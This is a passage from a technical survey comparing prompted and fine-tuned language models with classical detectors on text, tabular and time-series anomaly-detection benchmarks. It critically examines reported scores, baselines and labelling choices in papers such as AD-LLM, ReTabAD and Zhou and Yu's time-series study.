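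Isolation forest did badly, with AUROCs from 0.375 to 0.694 on OpenAI embeddings. One likely reason is that these embeddings spread a text's meaning over 3,072 dimensions, while each split in an isolation forest uses only one.

Some of the printed figures can't be right. On Yelp reviews, ECOD has an AUROC of 0.598 and an AUPRC of 0.864, but the highest average precision possible with that AUROC is about 0.67. Reaching it requires ranking about 60% of the anomalies above every normal text and the other 40% below. Precision is then 1 for the 60% and at most 0.17, the base rate, for the rest. On the emotion dataset, two different detectors have the same AUROC to four decimals. Neither dataset is among the five that Yang and colleagues later used to test prompted models.

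*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tests more embeddings, and its August 2026 revision combines 33 of them with ten detectors on 12 datasets. With the best embedding for each dataset, nearest neighbours averaged an AUROC of 0.907, the one-class SVM 0.897 and isolation forest 0.805. The three deep detectors averaged between 0.850 and 0.895, below the older nearest-neighbour and one-class SVM methods. Nearest neighbours averaged only 0.777 across all 33 embeddings, so the choice of embedding mattered a great deal. But choosing the best embedding for a dataset requires labelled anomalies, which a user in the one-class setting doesn't have.

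The results also depend heavily on which class is treated as the anomaly. When encyclopedia entries from one category were normal and entries from four others were anomalies, the best combinations reached 0.98 or more. When psychology abstracts were normal and abstracts from six other sciences were anomalies, the best reached only 0.81. The base rates are also odd, ranging from 12% to 62.5%, and in one test on film reviews most of the texts are "anomalies". The AUPRC values are therefore of little use for judging performance on a task where anomalies are rare.

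### Prompted models in AD-LLM

In *AD-LLM* (Findings of ACL, July 2025), Yang and colleagues tested three prompted models released in 2024, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, on five of the *NLP-ADBench* datasets. They compared them with 18 of the trained detectors, whose scores they copied from the earlier benchmark. Each model ran once without the anomaly's name in the prompt and once with it, and the table gives the AUROC for both runs.

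| Dataset (anomaly) | Best trained detector | GPT-4o, normal names only | GPT-4o, anomaly named | DeepSeek-V3, normal names only | DeepSeek-V3, anomaly named | Llama 3.1 8B, normal names only | Llama 3.1 8B, anomaly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (world) | 0.923 (LUNAR) | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.927 | 0.823 | 0.875 |
| BBC News (entertainment) | 0.973 (LUNAR) | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.821 | 0.958 | 0.791 | 0.861 |
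| IMDB film reviews (negative) | 0.737 (ECOD) | 0.935 | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.963 | 0.737 | 0.863 |
| N24 News (food) | 0.832 (LUNAR) | 0.767 | 0.990 | 0.821 | 0.951 | 0.627 | 0.878 |
| SMS (spam) | 0.940 (DATE) | 0.794 | 0.986 | 0.880 | 0.954 | 0.756 | 0.949 |

Yang and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 "consistently outperform baselines" is false when the prompt names only the normal classes. GPT-4o beats the best trained detector on AG News and IMDB but loses on the other three datasets. DeepSeek-V3 wins only on IMDB, as does Llama, by less than 0.001. The claim is nearly true when the prompt also names the anomalous class, with GPT-4o winning on all five datasets and DeepSeek-V3 on all but BBC News. By AUPRC, however, GPT-4o still trails LUNAR on AG News, with 0.631 against 0.692.

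On BBC News, GPT-4o trails by 0.016 in AUROC, a gap small enough to be sampling error. The test set contains only 62 anomalies, and for a sample of that size a common approximation puts the standard error of an AUROC of 0.96 at about 0.02. The deficits on N24 News and SMS are too large for sampling error to explain.

The comparison also puts the prompted models at a disadvantage, because the "best trained detector" is a different algorithm on different datasets, chosen by its test scores. Someone without labelled anomalies could not know that ECOD is the best choice for film reviews, or that it would score 0.432 on text messages. Using LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings on all five datasets gives an average of 0.819. GPT-4o averages 0.877 when given only the names of the normal classes, almost the same as the 0.881 from choosing the best detector for each dataset.

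Most of GPT-4o's lead over LUNAR comes from film reviews, on which all eight detectors that used BERT embeddings scored below 0.5, worse than guessing. Nothing in the detectors' input identified sentiment as the relevant property, whereas GPT-4o's prompt listed "positive" as the normal category. Because every review in the dataset is either positive or negative, that word also implies that the negative reviews are the anomalies.

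### What the anomaly's name changes

The effect of naming the anomaly is largest on N24 News, a set of New York Times articles with 23 normal categories, including travel, health, style and opinion. If the prompt doesn't include the word "food", a model can reasonably put a restaurant review under travel and a recipe under health. Adding the word raises GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.767 to 0.990 and its AUPRC from 0.325 to 0.901.

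When the prompt names the anomalous category, the task becomes topic classification. The prompt asks which listed category fits the text best, and the text counts as an anomaly if the answer is "food". A model can do this without detecting anything unusual. It would probably not flag an obituary, because obituaries aren't about food, even though they aren't among the normal categories either. For a new kind of fraud, nobody would have a category name to put in the prompt.

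Naming the target makes sense for a spam filter, whose operator knows what to look for, but the trained detectors in *AD-LLM* could not use the name. A fairer baseline, which Yang and colleagues did not test, would be a classifier that can use it, such as one that compares each text's embedding with the embeddings of the category names.

The trained detectors also had information that the models lacked, because they trained on normal texts from each dataset, from 1,206 articles for BBC News to 66,098 items for AG News. The models received none of these texts, although their original training data may have included some. A prompt that performs nearly as well as a trained detector is valuable to a company that has not yet collected any data, which is a good argument for the run with normal names only. The argument is weaker for the run that also named the anomalous class. A detector can learn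 from the 40,569 normal articles in N24 News that food is absent, but not that food is the only absent topic it will have to find.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving the models more context without naming the anomaly. They had each model write a description of every category and added these descriptions to its prompt. With descriptions of the normal categories only, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.879 on N24 News, which beat the best trained detector, and to 0.837 on SMS, which did not. The descriptions did not always help, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.910 to 0.879 on AG News. The prompt for writing the descriptions also included the dataset's name and original purpose, which mention spam in the case of SMS.

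A description based on general knowledge may not match what the people who labelled the data put in each category. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (October 2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, has a better design for separating general knowledge from knowledge of the dataset's categories. It prompts models with category names alone, with dictionary definitions, or with definitions drawn from the dataset. The dataset's "budget" category, for example, includes cheque stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which few people would guess from the name. The audit also counts unreadable replies as errors, whereas Yang and colleagues left them out. The audit is about classification, but testing an anomaly detector with the same three prompts would show how much of its score depends on knowing the designers' definition of normal.

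### Normal examples instead of names

The detection prompts in *AD-LLM* contain category names but no example texts. Xiao and Fan instead gave the model 100 normal texts, without category names, and ten texts to score. Their prompt asks for higher scores for any noticeable deviation in topic, intent, style, meaning or logic. They tested two small open models, Mistral 7B (version 0.2) and Llama 3 8B. For comparison, they ran nearest neighbours and an autoencoder on embeddings from adapted versions of the same models, with 1,000 normal texts for training. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal items, so a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly.

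| | Average AUROC over 12 datasets | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | SMS spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 0.559 | 0.731 | 0.821 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.546 | 0.500 | 0.809 | 0.865 |
| Nearest neighbours, Mistral embeddings | 0.792 | 0.547 | 0.537 | 0.855 |
| Autoencoder, Mistral embeddings | 0.811 | 0.540 | 0.556 | 0.876 |
| Nearest neighbours, Llama embeddings | 0.768 | 0.510 | 0.485 | 0.928 |
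| Autoencoder, Llama embeddings | 0.790 | 0.504 | 0.515 | 0.927 |

The prompted models were barely better than chance on average, but they outperformed the other methods on film reviews. Xiao and Fan conclude that prompting suits shifts in sentiment, while embeddings suit departures from the distribution of normal texts. The result for film reviews agrees with *AD-LLM* and is more impressive in one way, because this prompt never mentions sentiment. Either the models inferred from the examples that sentiment mattered, or they tend to rate negative texts as less normal regardless of the examples. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but repeating it with negative reviews as the normal class would.

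Some of Llama 3 8B's failures probably come from prompts that did not fit, rather than from an inability to recognise odd texts, and this may explain the poor average. The model scored exactly 0.500 on three datasets, including IMDB, which is what a detector gets if it gives every text the same score. It can take in about 8,000 tokens, but IMDB reviews average 290 tokens in the version that *NLP-ADBench* uses, so 100 of them need about 29,000. Llama did well only on SMS and SST-2, whose texts are single messages or sentences. Mistral, which can take in about 32,000 tokens, did much better on IMDB.

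Llama's AUPRC on those three datasets is also 0.500. When a model gives every text the same score, its AUPRC equals the share of anomalies in the test set, so half of the test texts must have been anomalies. A batch of ten would contain about five, which is unusual for anomaly detection and may confuse a model that compares the texts in a batch.

### Writing training texts and choosing a detector

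*AD-LLM* includes two experiments in which a language model assists a trained detector. In one, GPT-4o wrote extra normal texts for detectors that had only ten real examples per category (three for N24 News). It first produced sets of three keywords, from general to specific, and then wrote one text for each set. Averaged over the five datasets, the AUROC of an autoencoder on OpenAI embeddings rose from 0.564 to 0.741, and LUNAR and ECOD also improved. AUROC fell for isolation forest (0.615 to 0.593), LOF (0.701 to 0.621) and DeepSVDD (0.593 to 0.512). Yang and colleagues suggest that the added variety blurs the boundaries these three rely on.

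These averages are unreliable. For every detector trained with synthetic texts, the printed results for AG News, IMDB and N24 News are identical to four decimals, which is almost certainly a copying error. The figures for BBC News and SMS are distinct. Four of the eight detectors improved on BBC News, but seven got worse on SMS.

In the other experiment, four reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek recommended a detector for each dataset, given a description of the dataset, sample texts and the abstracts of the papers that introduced the detectors. Their picks beat the average trained detector in 14 of 20 cases but usually fell well short of the best one. On BBC News, for example, the four models' picks averaged between 0.68 and 0.73, while the average detector scored 0.718 and the best 0.973. The models gave generic reasons for their picks, such as a method being "effective for high-dimensional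 data". Even when the prompt contained no information about the dataset or the detectors, each model chose some detectors more often than others, and two of the four chose LUNAR most often.

### Requests outside a system's scope

A bank's chatbot has to recognise requests it was not built to handle. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and Xu and Ding survey it together with anomaly detection. It differs from anomaly detection mainly in that the system must also classify the requests it does handle. The tests are built in almost the same way as the relabelled benchmarks, except that the "anomalies" are classes or whole datasets the system was not trained on.

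Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested how much detection depends on how different the known and unknown classes are. They used embeddings from the original LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and scored each text by its distance from known examples. In the far condition, the unknown texts came from other datasets, such as general-knowledge questions among sentences from film reviews. When distance was measured by the angle between embeddings, AUROC was at least 0.99 for every model size. In the near condition, the known and unknown texts were requests from the same domain, such as transferring money and checking a balance. The smallest model's AUROC was 0.891 on banking and 0.887 on travel, and the largest model's was 0.956 and 0.976.

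The differences look larger when expressed as error rates. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the known banking requests, a detector using the smallest model's embeddings also accepts 59% of the unknown ones, while one using the largest model's embeddings accepts 20%. Fine-tuning on the known requests improved detection in the near condition. The far condition is a weak test because the datasets differ in format and style as well as meaning, so a detector can separate them without using the meaning of the text.

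Liu and colleagues also scored texts by the probability the model gave to its most likely class name. Without fine-tuning, this did much worse. In the far condition, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.94, and larger models were not reliably better. In these 2023 models, the embeddings contained information about unfamiliar texts that the answer probabilities did not reflect.

A chatbot has to respond immediately, so speed matters as well as accuracy. *DROID* (2025), a paper on detecting out-of-scope requests, describes prompted language models as strong at the task but says they are often too slow and use too much memory for real-time use. It notes that small, well-adapted models remain competitive.

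### Tests from 2026

Neither *AD-LLM* nor the August 2026 revision of *Text-ADBench* includes a model released in 2026, so the scores above are out of date as a measure of what prompting can do. Newer models accept far longer prompts, which would remove the problem that probably affected Llama 3 8B. But a better model would not fix the doubtful labels in AG News or settle what "normal" means when the prompt doesn't specify it.

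*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (February 2026) replaces relabelled topics with texts written by language models. The texts cover seven types of textual anomaly, which other models try to detect. No model was best on every type. GPT-4o-mini beat a Claude model by 3.5 points on one type, and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat it by 4.5 points on another. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more than a year old when the paper appeared. The benchmark's scores are accuracies on generated texts, so they aren't comparable with the AUROCs in *AD-LLM*.

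## Table benchmarks, with and without the meaning of the columns

Many tables in the standard collections contain only numbers, with no indication of what they measure. *CausalTAD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 tables from ODDS, 21 of which have no column names. In these tables, a language model can look only for statistical anomalies. A newer benchmark design restores the column names, units and background notes. Language models do better with this information, but much of the gain comes from a description of the anomalies themselves.

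### Prompted models on bare numbers

In 2024, *Anomaly Detection of Tabular Data Using LLMs* used 30 ODDS tables to test the column-by-column prompts described earlier. Some models accepted only short prompts, so Aodong Li and colleagues used 150 random rows and the first ten columns of each table. The scores below are averages over three runs.

| Detector | Average AUROC over 30 tables |
|---|---|
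| ECOD | 0.755 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 0.741 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.707 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on invented batches | 0.691 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.683 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.624 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on invented batches | 0.600 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.511 |

Aodong Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is on a par with the state of the art, and it does match these two classical detectors. GPT-4 beat ECOD on 16 of the 30 tables, and their averages differ by 0.014, less than the standard deviation of 0.022 in GPT-4's average across runs. But they did not test isolation forest, and cutting down the tables made the comparison noisy. In the speech table, for example, 1.65% of the rows are anomalies, so a sample of 150 rows contains two or three, and the sample keeps only the first ten of 400 columns. GPT-4 averaged 0.449 on this table, with a standard deviation of 0.343.

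GPT-4's scores are within 0.10 of ECOD's on 27 of the 30 tables, probably because both methods treat each column separately. Nearest neighbours, which compares whole rows, scored 0.961 on the vowels table, against 0.659 for GPT-4 and 0.626 for ECOD. But on Mulcross, an artificial table whose anomalies form tight clusters, it scored only 0.111, against 0.886 for GPT-4 and 0.954 for ECOD. All the language models in this test are now old. A newer one would probably misread fewer columns, but with these prompts it would still miss rows whose values are odd only in combination.

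### Small models fine-tuned on normal rows

AnoLLM, Tsai and colleagues' method, doesn't have this limit, because it scores a row by how improbable the whole row is under a fine-tuned model. They used two very small models, with 135 and 360 million parameters, and compared them with four classical and eight deep detectors in the one-class setting. They trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half and all the anomalies. They collected six datasets that mix numbers, categories and free text. Wang and colleagues reprint those scores beside those of their own method, CausalTAD. The table shows a selection, with the larger model for both AnoLLM and CausalTAD. SLAD is the deep detector with the highest average.

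| Dataset | Isolation forest | Nearest neighbours | SLAD | AnoLLM | CausalTAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake job posts (some free text) | 0.755 | 0.636 | 0.603 | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| 20 newsgroups (free text only) | 0.623 | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Online shopping fraud | 0.501 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Lymphography | 0.673 | 0.860 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Seismic | 0.692 | 0.738 | 0.714 | 0.746 | 0.791 |
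| Vehicle insurance | 0.496 | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.555 | 0.589 |
| Average | 0.623 | 0.727 | 0.746 | 0.810 | 0.833 |

AnoLLM has a higher average than any of the 12 other detectors that Tsai and colleagues tested, but most of its lead comes from the two datasets with free text. On those two, it averages 0.783, compared with 0.689 for isolation forest, the best of the other detectors. On the remaining four, it averages 0.824, compared with 0.809 for the best of the others, an autoencoder method called RCA. Lymphography alone could account for a gap of that size, because it contains only six anomalies, and moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the middle lowers the score on that dataset by about 0.08.

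The comparison on free text also favours AnoLLM. For the other detectors, Tsai and colleagues averaged the word2vec vectors of all the words in each text column. Word2vec dates from 2013, and averaging discards word order. Nearest neighbours on modern text embeddings would be a stronger baseline, since the choice of embedding mattered a lot in Xiao and Fan's tests. The 20 newsgroups dataset is also hardly a table, because its only column contains the text of a message.

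Tsai and colleagues report that AnoLLM performed on a par with the best baselines, nearest neighbours and two deep methods, on 30 mostly numerical ODDS tables. Most of these tables have no column names, so they labelled the unnamed columns A, B, C and so on. The meaning of the columns therefore can't explain much of the result. The model learns the distribution of the values from the training rows, as the other detectors do. Tsai and colleagues also found that larger models brought little improvement. Wang and colleagues found the same with their method, which scored 0.783, 0.791 and 0.785 on the seismic data with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

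### Ordering the columns by cause and effect

AnoLLM shuffles the columns. Wang and colleagues argue that causes should come before their effects. In their example, a very high salary for a job that requires little education or skill looks suspicious unless the model has already read in the job description that the work is extremely hazardous. CausalTAD chooses the column order in four steps.

1. GPT-4 proposes broad factors, such as "compensation", each of which draws on one or more columns. A second language model gives every training row a value for each factor.
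2. A causal discovery algorithm estimates which factors influence which, and how strongly. The weight w(i→j) is the total strength of the links from factors that use column i to factors that use column j.
3. A solver looks for the column order π that maximises Σ w(i→j) · 1[π(i) < π(j)], which is the total weight of the links that run forwards. It keeps several orders that reach at least 90% of the maximum.
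4. Fine-tuning and scoring then follow AnoLLM, except that each column's contribution to the score is multiplied by the number of factors that use the column.

On fake job posts, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.800 with random orders, about 0.84 with causal orders and 0.873 with causal orders and column weights. Longer training may explain part of this gain. Wang and colleagues trained for up to 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, whereas Tsai and colleagues trained AnoLLM for 2,000 steps at 0.00005. The comparison uses the published AnoLLM scores. In the ablation (a test that removes one component at a time), the score for random orders matches the published one, so it probably doesn't come from a run with the longer training either.

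The order would make no difference to a perfect model, so if causal orders help, it must be because a small model learns some conditional probabilities more easily than others. Predicting a salary from a job description is presumably easier than the other way round.

### Restoring names, units and descriptions

For *ReTabAD* (October 2025), Yoon and colleagues traced 20 tables to their sources. They restored the original units and category names, corrected errors in the ADBench versions, and described every column. They used the same split as AnoLLM, with half of the normal rows for training. They ran 16 trained detectors, including AnoLLM, and prompted five models from 2024 and 2025 to write a score between 0 and 1 for each row, 15 rows at a time.

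Every model received four versions of the prompt:

- **Ranges only.** The prompt gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of each numerical column among the normal training rows, and the values that occur in each categorical column. Codes such as AA and AB replace the column names.
- **Ranges and columns.** The prompt adds the real names and a description of each column.
- **Descriptions only.** The prompt describes the columns, the dataset and the anomaly label, but leaves out the ranges.
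- **Everything.** The prompt contains the ranges and all the descriptions.

| Average AUROC over 20 tables | Ranges only | Ranges and columns | Descriptions only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.692 | 0.703 | 0.705 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.696 | 0.712 | 0.632 | 0.735 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.725 | 0.735 | 0.741 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.665 | 0.716 | 0.631 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.691 | 0.721 | 0.673 | 0.847 |

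Among the trained detectors, isolation forest averaged 0.778, the one-class SVM 0.803 and MCM, a deep method that hides some cells of a row and predicts them from the others, 0.825. When given only ranges, all five language models did worse than isolation forest, which had access to the full training rows. With descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than every trained detector, but the other four models still averaged less than isolation forest. AnoLLM, which uses the column names but no descriptions, averaged 0.769.

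Yoon and colleagues report an average gain of 7.6 percentage points from full descriptions, although the averages in their table imply 7.3. Gemini gained 15.6 points, and the other four models gained 5.2 on average.

Gemini's lead over the trained detectors is also less secure than the averages suggest, because it comes from four tables (churn, census, vertebral and glioma). On the other 16, MCM averages 0.862 and Gemini 0.849. Gemini loses its lead when the detectors are compared by AUPRC. Averaging the per-table scores that Yoon and colleagues report gives 0.625 for Gemini, 0.636 for the one-class SVM, 0.653 for MCM and 0.681 for SLAD. However, Yoon and colleagues searched over settings for each trained detector and do not state how they chose the final ones. If they used the test labels, the trained detectors' scores are higher than a user could expect.

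### What "zero-shot" includes

Yoon and colleagues call all of these prompts zero-shot, but the ranges taken from the training data matter a great deal. On the quasar table, which lists measurements of light from stars, galaxies and quasars, Gemini scored 0.961 with the full prompt and 0.269 without the ranges. A score this far below 0.5 means it usually ranked stars and galaxies as more anomalous than quasars. It still had descriptions of the label and every column, but apparently could not tell which measurements were unusual.

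Adding the names and descriptions of the columns to the ranges raised AUROC by 2.4 points on average across the five models. Adding descriptions of the dataset and the label, which explain what the anomalies are, raised it by another 4.9 points, about two thirds of the total gain.

The prompts differ in other ways too, so these figures are only a rough guide. The full prompt tells the model to act as a senior expert and gives much longer instructions, including one to use the label definition. Real column names may also help a model recall a public table from its training data. A cleaner test would describe the dataset and the columns but withhold the label, and none of the four versions does that.

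The vertebral table shows how much a score can depend on the label. It contains six spinal measurements from 310 patients, most of whom have a slipped disc or a displaced vertebra. Yoon and colleagues treat the sick patients as normal and the 100 healthy ones as anomalies. Gemini scored 0.403 when the prompt gave ranges and column descriptions, and 0.872 when it gave the label description but no ranges. Qwen3 scored 0.221 with the second prompt, so it ranked the sick patient as more anomalous in 78% of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. It evidently could distinguish the two groups but used the usual meaning of "abnormal".

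Churn is a similar case, except that its anomalies are not odd even in the ordinary sense. They are telephone customers who cancelled their contracts, and they make up 27% of the table and 42% of the test set. With ranges and column descriptions, no model scored above 0.533. With everything in the prompt, Gemini scored 0.809 and Claude 0.805, well above the best trained detector, GOAD, at 0.683. A model looking for customers about to leave can use general knowledge, such as that people on monthly contracts leave more often than those on long ones. As with the named categories in *AD-LLM*, the model is predicting a known outcome, and a fair comparison would be with something like a few rules written by someone in the industry.

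### Glioma, census and backdoor

The glioma table describes patients with brain tumours, and almost all its columns record whether the tumour has a particular gene mutation. Lower-grade tumours count as normal, and glioblastomas, the most aggressive type, count as anomalies. With ranges only, the prompt is little more than a list of coded columns with yes-or-no values, and Gemini scored 0.586. With the full prompt, it scored 0.895, slightly more than SLAD's 0.886. Adding column descriptions to the ranges raised Gemini's score only to 0.651, and most of the gain came once the prompt also named glioblastoma as the target. Yoon and colleagues, however, attribute the gain to the column descriptions, from which a reader can learn, for example, that a value of 1 means a mutation in the gene ATRX.

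Gemini seems to have used relevant medical knowledge. Yoon and colleagues trained a classifier on the true labels, calculated which columns contributed most to its output for each anomaly, and compared these with the columns Gemini gave as its reasons. For the most important column, agreement (an F1 score) rose from 0.009 when Gemini had only the ranges to 0.551 when it had all the information. The columns it cited then included the genes IDH1 and TP53. However, this agreement is a poor guide to how well Gemini detects anomalies. On the quasar table, agreement fell from 0.762 to 0.497, while Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.961.

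Qwen3's printed AUROCs on glioma are identical to those on a table of glass samples for all three prompts that describe the columns, almost certainly because of a copying error. Its apparent rise on glioma from 0.568 to 0.867 is therefore unreliable.

The census gain is doubtful as well. The anomalies are people who earn more than 50,000 dollars, and Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.662 to 0.895 with full descriptions. No other model gained more than 0.053. Gemini's AUPRC on the same table fell from 0.228 to 0.188. About 11% of the test rows are anomalies, and at that rate an AUROC of 0.895 implies an average precision of at least about 0.32, so the reported AUROC, the reported AUPRC or both must be wrong.

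On the backdoor table, which records network traffic with and without a type of cyberattack, the language models did clearly worse than the trained detectors. Gemini scored 0.827 with everything in the prompt, against 0.888 for isolation forest and 0.973 for a deep version of it. Full descriptions lowered GPT-4.1's score from 0.743 to 0.709 and Claude's from 0.812 to 0.776. The language models probably did worse because the attacks show up in how the 42 columns combine. The trained detectors could learn the normal combinations from about 24,000 rows, whereas the prompt summarised each column separately, and general knowledge of network traffic did not make up for that.

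The difference is much larger in AUPRC. Gemini scored 0.161, while NeuTraL, another deep detector, scored 0.908. Attacks make up about 5% of the test rows, and most of Gemini's alerts would be ordinary traffic.

### Having the model write the detector

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Detector*, do not ask the model to judge any rows. They have it write a Python program once for each table, and the program then scores the rows. The prompt contains three summaries of the normal training rows. One lists the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each numerical column and the share of each category. Another is an estimated graph of which columns influence which. The last is a set of up to 100 representative rows. The program computes

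S(x) = S_outlier(x) + S_causal(x) + S_density(x),

where each term has a fixed maximum and the total lies between 0 and 100. S_outlier penalises values many standard deviations from the mean, values outside the training range, and rare categories. S_causal penalises a column with an abnormal value when the columns that influence it look normal. S_density is based on the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

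where μ contains the column means and Σ their variances and covariances. The distance takes correlations between columns into account. In a table where height and weight rise together, it would be large for an adult of 187 cm and 52 kg, whom ECOD missed in the earlier example.

This August 2026 paper tests the most recent language models of any comparison here, although all three date from late 2025. The table gives average AUROCs on 12 datasets that mostly mix numbers and categories. ICL is the best of the deep detectors that don't use a language model.

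| Detector | Average AUROC over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| Program written by Gemini 3.0 | 0.741 |
| Program written by GPT-5.2 | 0.722 |
| Program written by DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.707 |
| AnoLLM | 0.697 |
| ICL | 0.694 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.681 |
| ECOD | 0.646 |
| Isolation forest | 0.611 |

Two datasets account for most of Gemini's lead over AnoLLM. On NHIS, a table with four columns, the program scored 0.885 and AnoLLM 0.534, although ICL reached 0.850. On the online shopping fraud data, the program scored 0.710 and AnoLLM 0.604. Averaged over the other ten datasets, the scores were 0.729 and 0.723. No detector reached 0.60 on four of the 12 datasets, so differences there are mostly noise. In one of these four, a table of spyware attacks, 76% of the rows are labeled as anomalies.

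The fraud scores also contradict earlier ones. Nearest neighbours and AnoLLM both score 1.000 on this dataset in the results that Wang and colleagues reprint, but 0.501 and 0.604 in those of Nguyen and colleagues. The two versions of the dataset have the same number of rows and anomalies, but one has seven columns and the other eight, so the two groups evidently prepared the data differently. The perfect score from nearest neighbours suggests that some column in the earlier version revealed which rows were anomalies. But on lymphography and vehicle insurance, the two papers' scores for AnoLLM agree to within 0.002.

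On 12 purely numerical datasets, the program averaged about 0.91, slightly higher than AnoLLM. Several classical and deep detectors scored between 0.85 and 0.91. As in the earlier tests, language models had a smaller advantage when the data contained only numbers.

It isn't clear how much the language model contributes to the program's success. With only the column statistics in the prompt, the average on the mixed datasets was 0.711, higher than that of any competing detector. Adding the causal graph raised it to 0.725, and adding the representative rows raised it to 0.741. The prompt also specifies how to score each component, so a programmer could write a similar fixed program and run it on every table. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the model adapts the program to the meaning of each dataset, but their ablations didn't test a fixed program or a prompt without column names.

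## Time series: synthetic anomalies compared with recorded signals

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the pressure in a pump recorded every second. Researchers test language models on time series in two ways. One is to generate a clean signal, plant a known kind of anomaly in it and check whether the model finds it. Planted anomalies have exact labels but may be simpler than real faults. The other is to use signals recorded from real equipment, with faults that people have marked. These faults are realistic, but their labels are often wrong.

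### Four kinds of planted anomaly

Zhou and Yu (2025), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, generated 400 series of 1,000 values for each of four kinds of anomaly:

- **Point:** a regular wave becomes noisy and unpredictable for a short stretch.
- **Range:** random noise around zero contains sudden spikes far outside its usual range.
- **Trend:** a slowly rising signal starts to rise much faster, or to fall.
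- **Frequency:** a regular wave oscillates three times as fast for a short stretch.

Zhou and Yu tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, InternVL2 (76 billion parameters) and Qwen-VL-Chat. They give the GPT-4o-mini version as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is the name of the larger GPT-4o. Each model received the series either as digits or as a plot, and had to list the start and end of every anomaly. Zhou and Yu used 13 prompts with digits and eight with plots. Between 2% and 4% of the values are anomalous, and some series contain no anomaly.

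The ordinary F1 score penalizes such answers heavily. If an anomaly runs from step 500 to step 509 and the model marks steps 510 to 530, its F1 is 0, although a user would be looking in almost the right place. Zhou and Yu therefore use affinity F1, which gives partial credit based on how close the alarms are to the true anomalies. The table shows each model's best affinity F1 over all its prompts. These scores overstate how well the models would do in practice, because a user without labels could not know which prompt to choose.

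| | Point | Range | Trend | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, digits | 0.433 | 0.507 | 0.212 | 0.536 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, plot | 0.953 | 0.824 | 0.673 | 0.439 |
| GPT-4o-mini, digits | 0.472 | 0.432 | 0.262 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plot | 0.730 | 0.767 | 0.575 | 0.286 |
| InternVL2, digits | 0.378 | 0.355 | 0.474 | 0.332 |
| InternVL2, plot | 0.704 | 0.758 | 0.536 | 0.384 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, digits | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.033 |
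| Qwen-VL-Chat, plot | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.323 | 0.441 |
| Isolation forest | 0.474 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.603 |
| Flagging the top and bottom 2% of values | 0.464 | 0.581 | 0.265 | 0.586 |
| Answering "no anomalies" every time | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.575 | 0.100 |

The last row gives the share of series without an anomaly. A model gets full marks for raising no alarm on such a series, so this share is also the score for never reporting an anomaly. For trends it is 0.575, so the scores in that column need careful reading. GPT-4o-mini scored exactly 0.575 on trend plots, and did so with almost every plot prompt. Gemini scored 0.673, which implies an average of only 0.23 on the series with an anomaly if it raised no false alarms on the others.

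Isolation forest has the highest score on frequency anomalies, but evidently because it flagged every moment of every series. Its precision, 3.41%, equals the share of anomalous moments in the data, and its recall, 90%, equals the share of series with an anomaly. Flagging everything is useless, but it still gets a fairly high affinity F1. On series with an anomaly, its recall is 1 and its precision, judging by these results, is about 0.5, which gives an F1 of about 0.67. No language model beat this strategy on frequency anomalies, whether it was given the series as digits or as plots.

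On point and range anomalies, all four models did far better with plots than with digits, and three of them clearly beat both simple baselines. These baselines are weak, however. Flagging extreme values ignores their order, and Zhou and Yu included both methods only as a sanity check.

### Which hypotheses survived

Zhou and Yu designed the experiment to test seven claims, some from earlier papers on forecasting with language models. For each claim, they changed one thing about the prompt, the data or the model and compared the scores.

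| Claim | What they changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning does not help | Asked for reasoning, or for the answer only | Retained |
| Models recognise periodic signals because they tend to repeat tokens | Added slight noise, so that the digits no longer repeat exactly | Rejected |
| Models extend trends by doing arithmetic | Taught the model a false rule for addition | Rejected |
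| Anomalies are easier to find in plots than in digits | Showed the same series both ways | Retained |
| Models have the same blind spots as people | Used changes of slope too slight for people to see | Rejected |
| Shorter inputs help, even if they lose information | Cut each series from 1,000 values to 300 | Retained |
| Results carry over between model families | Repeated everything on four models | Rejected |

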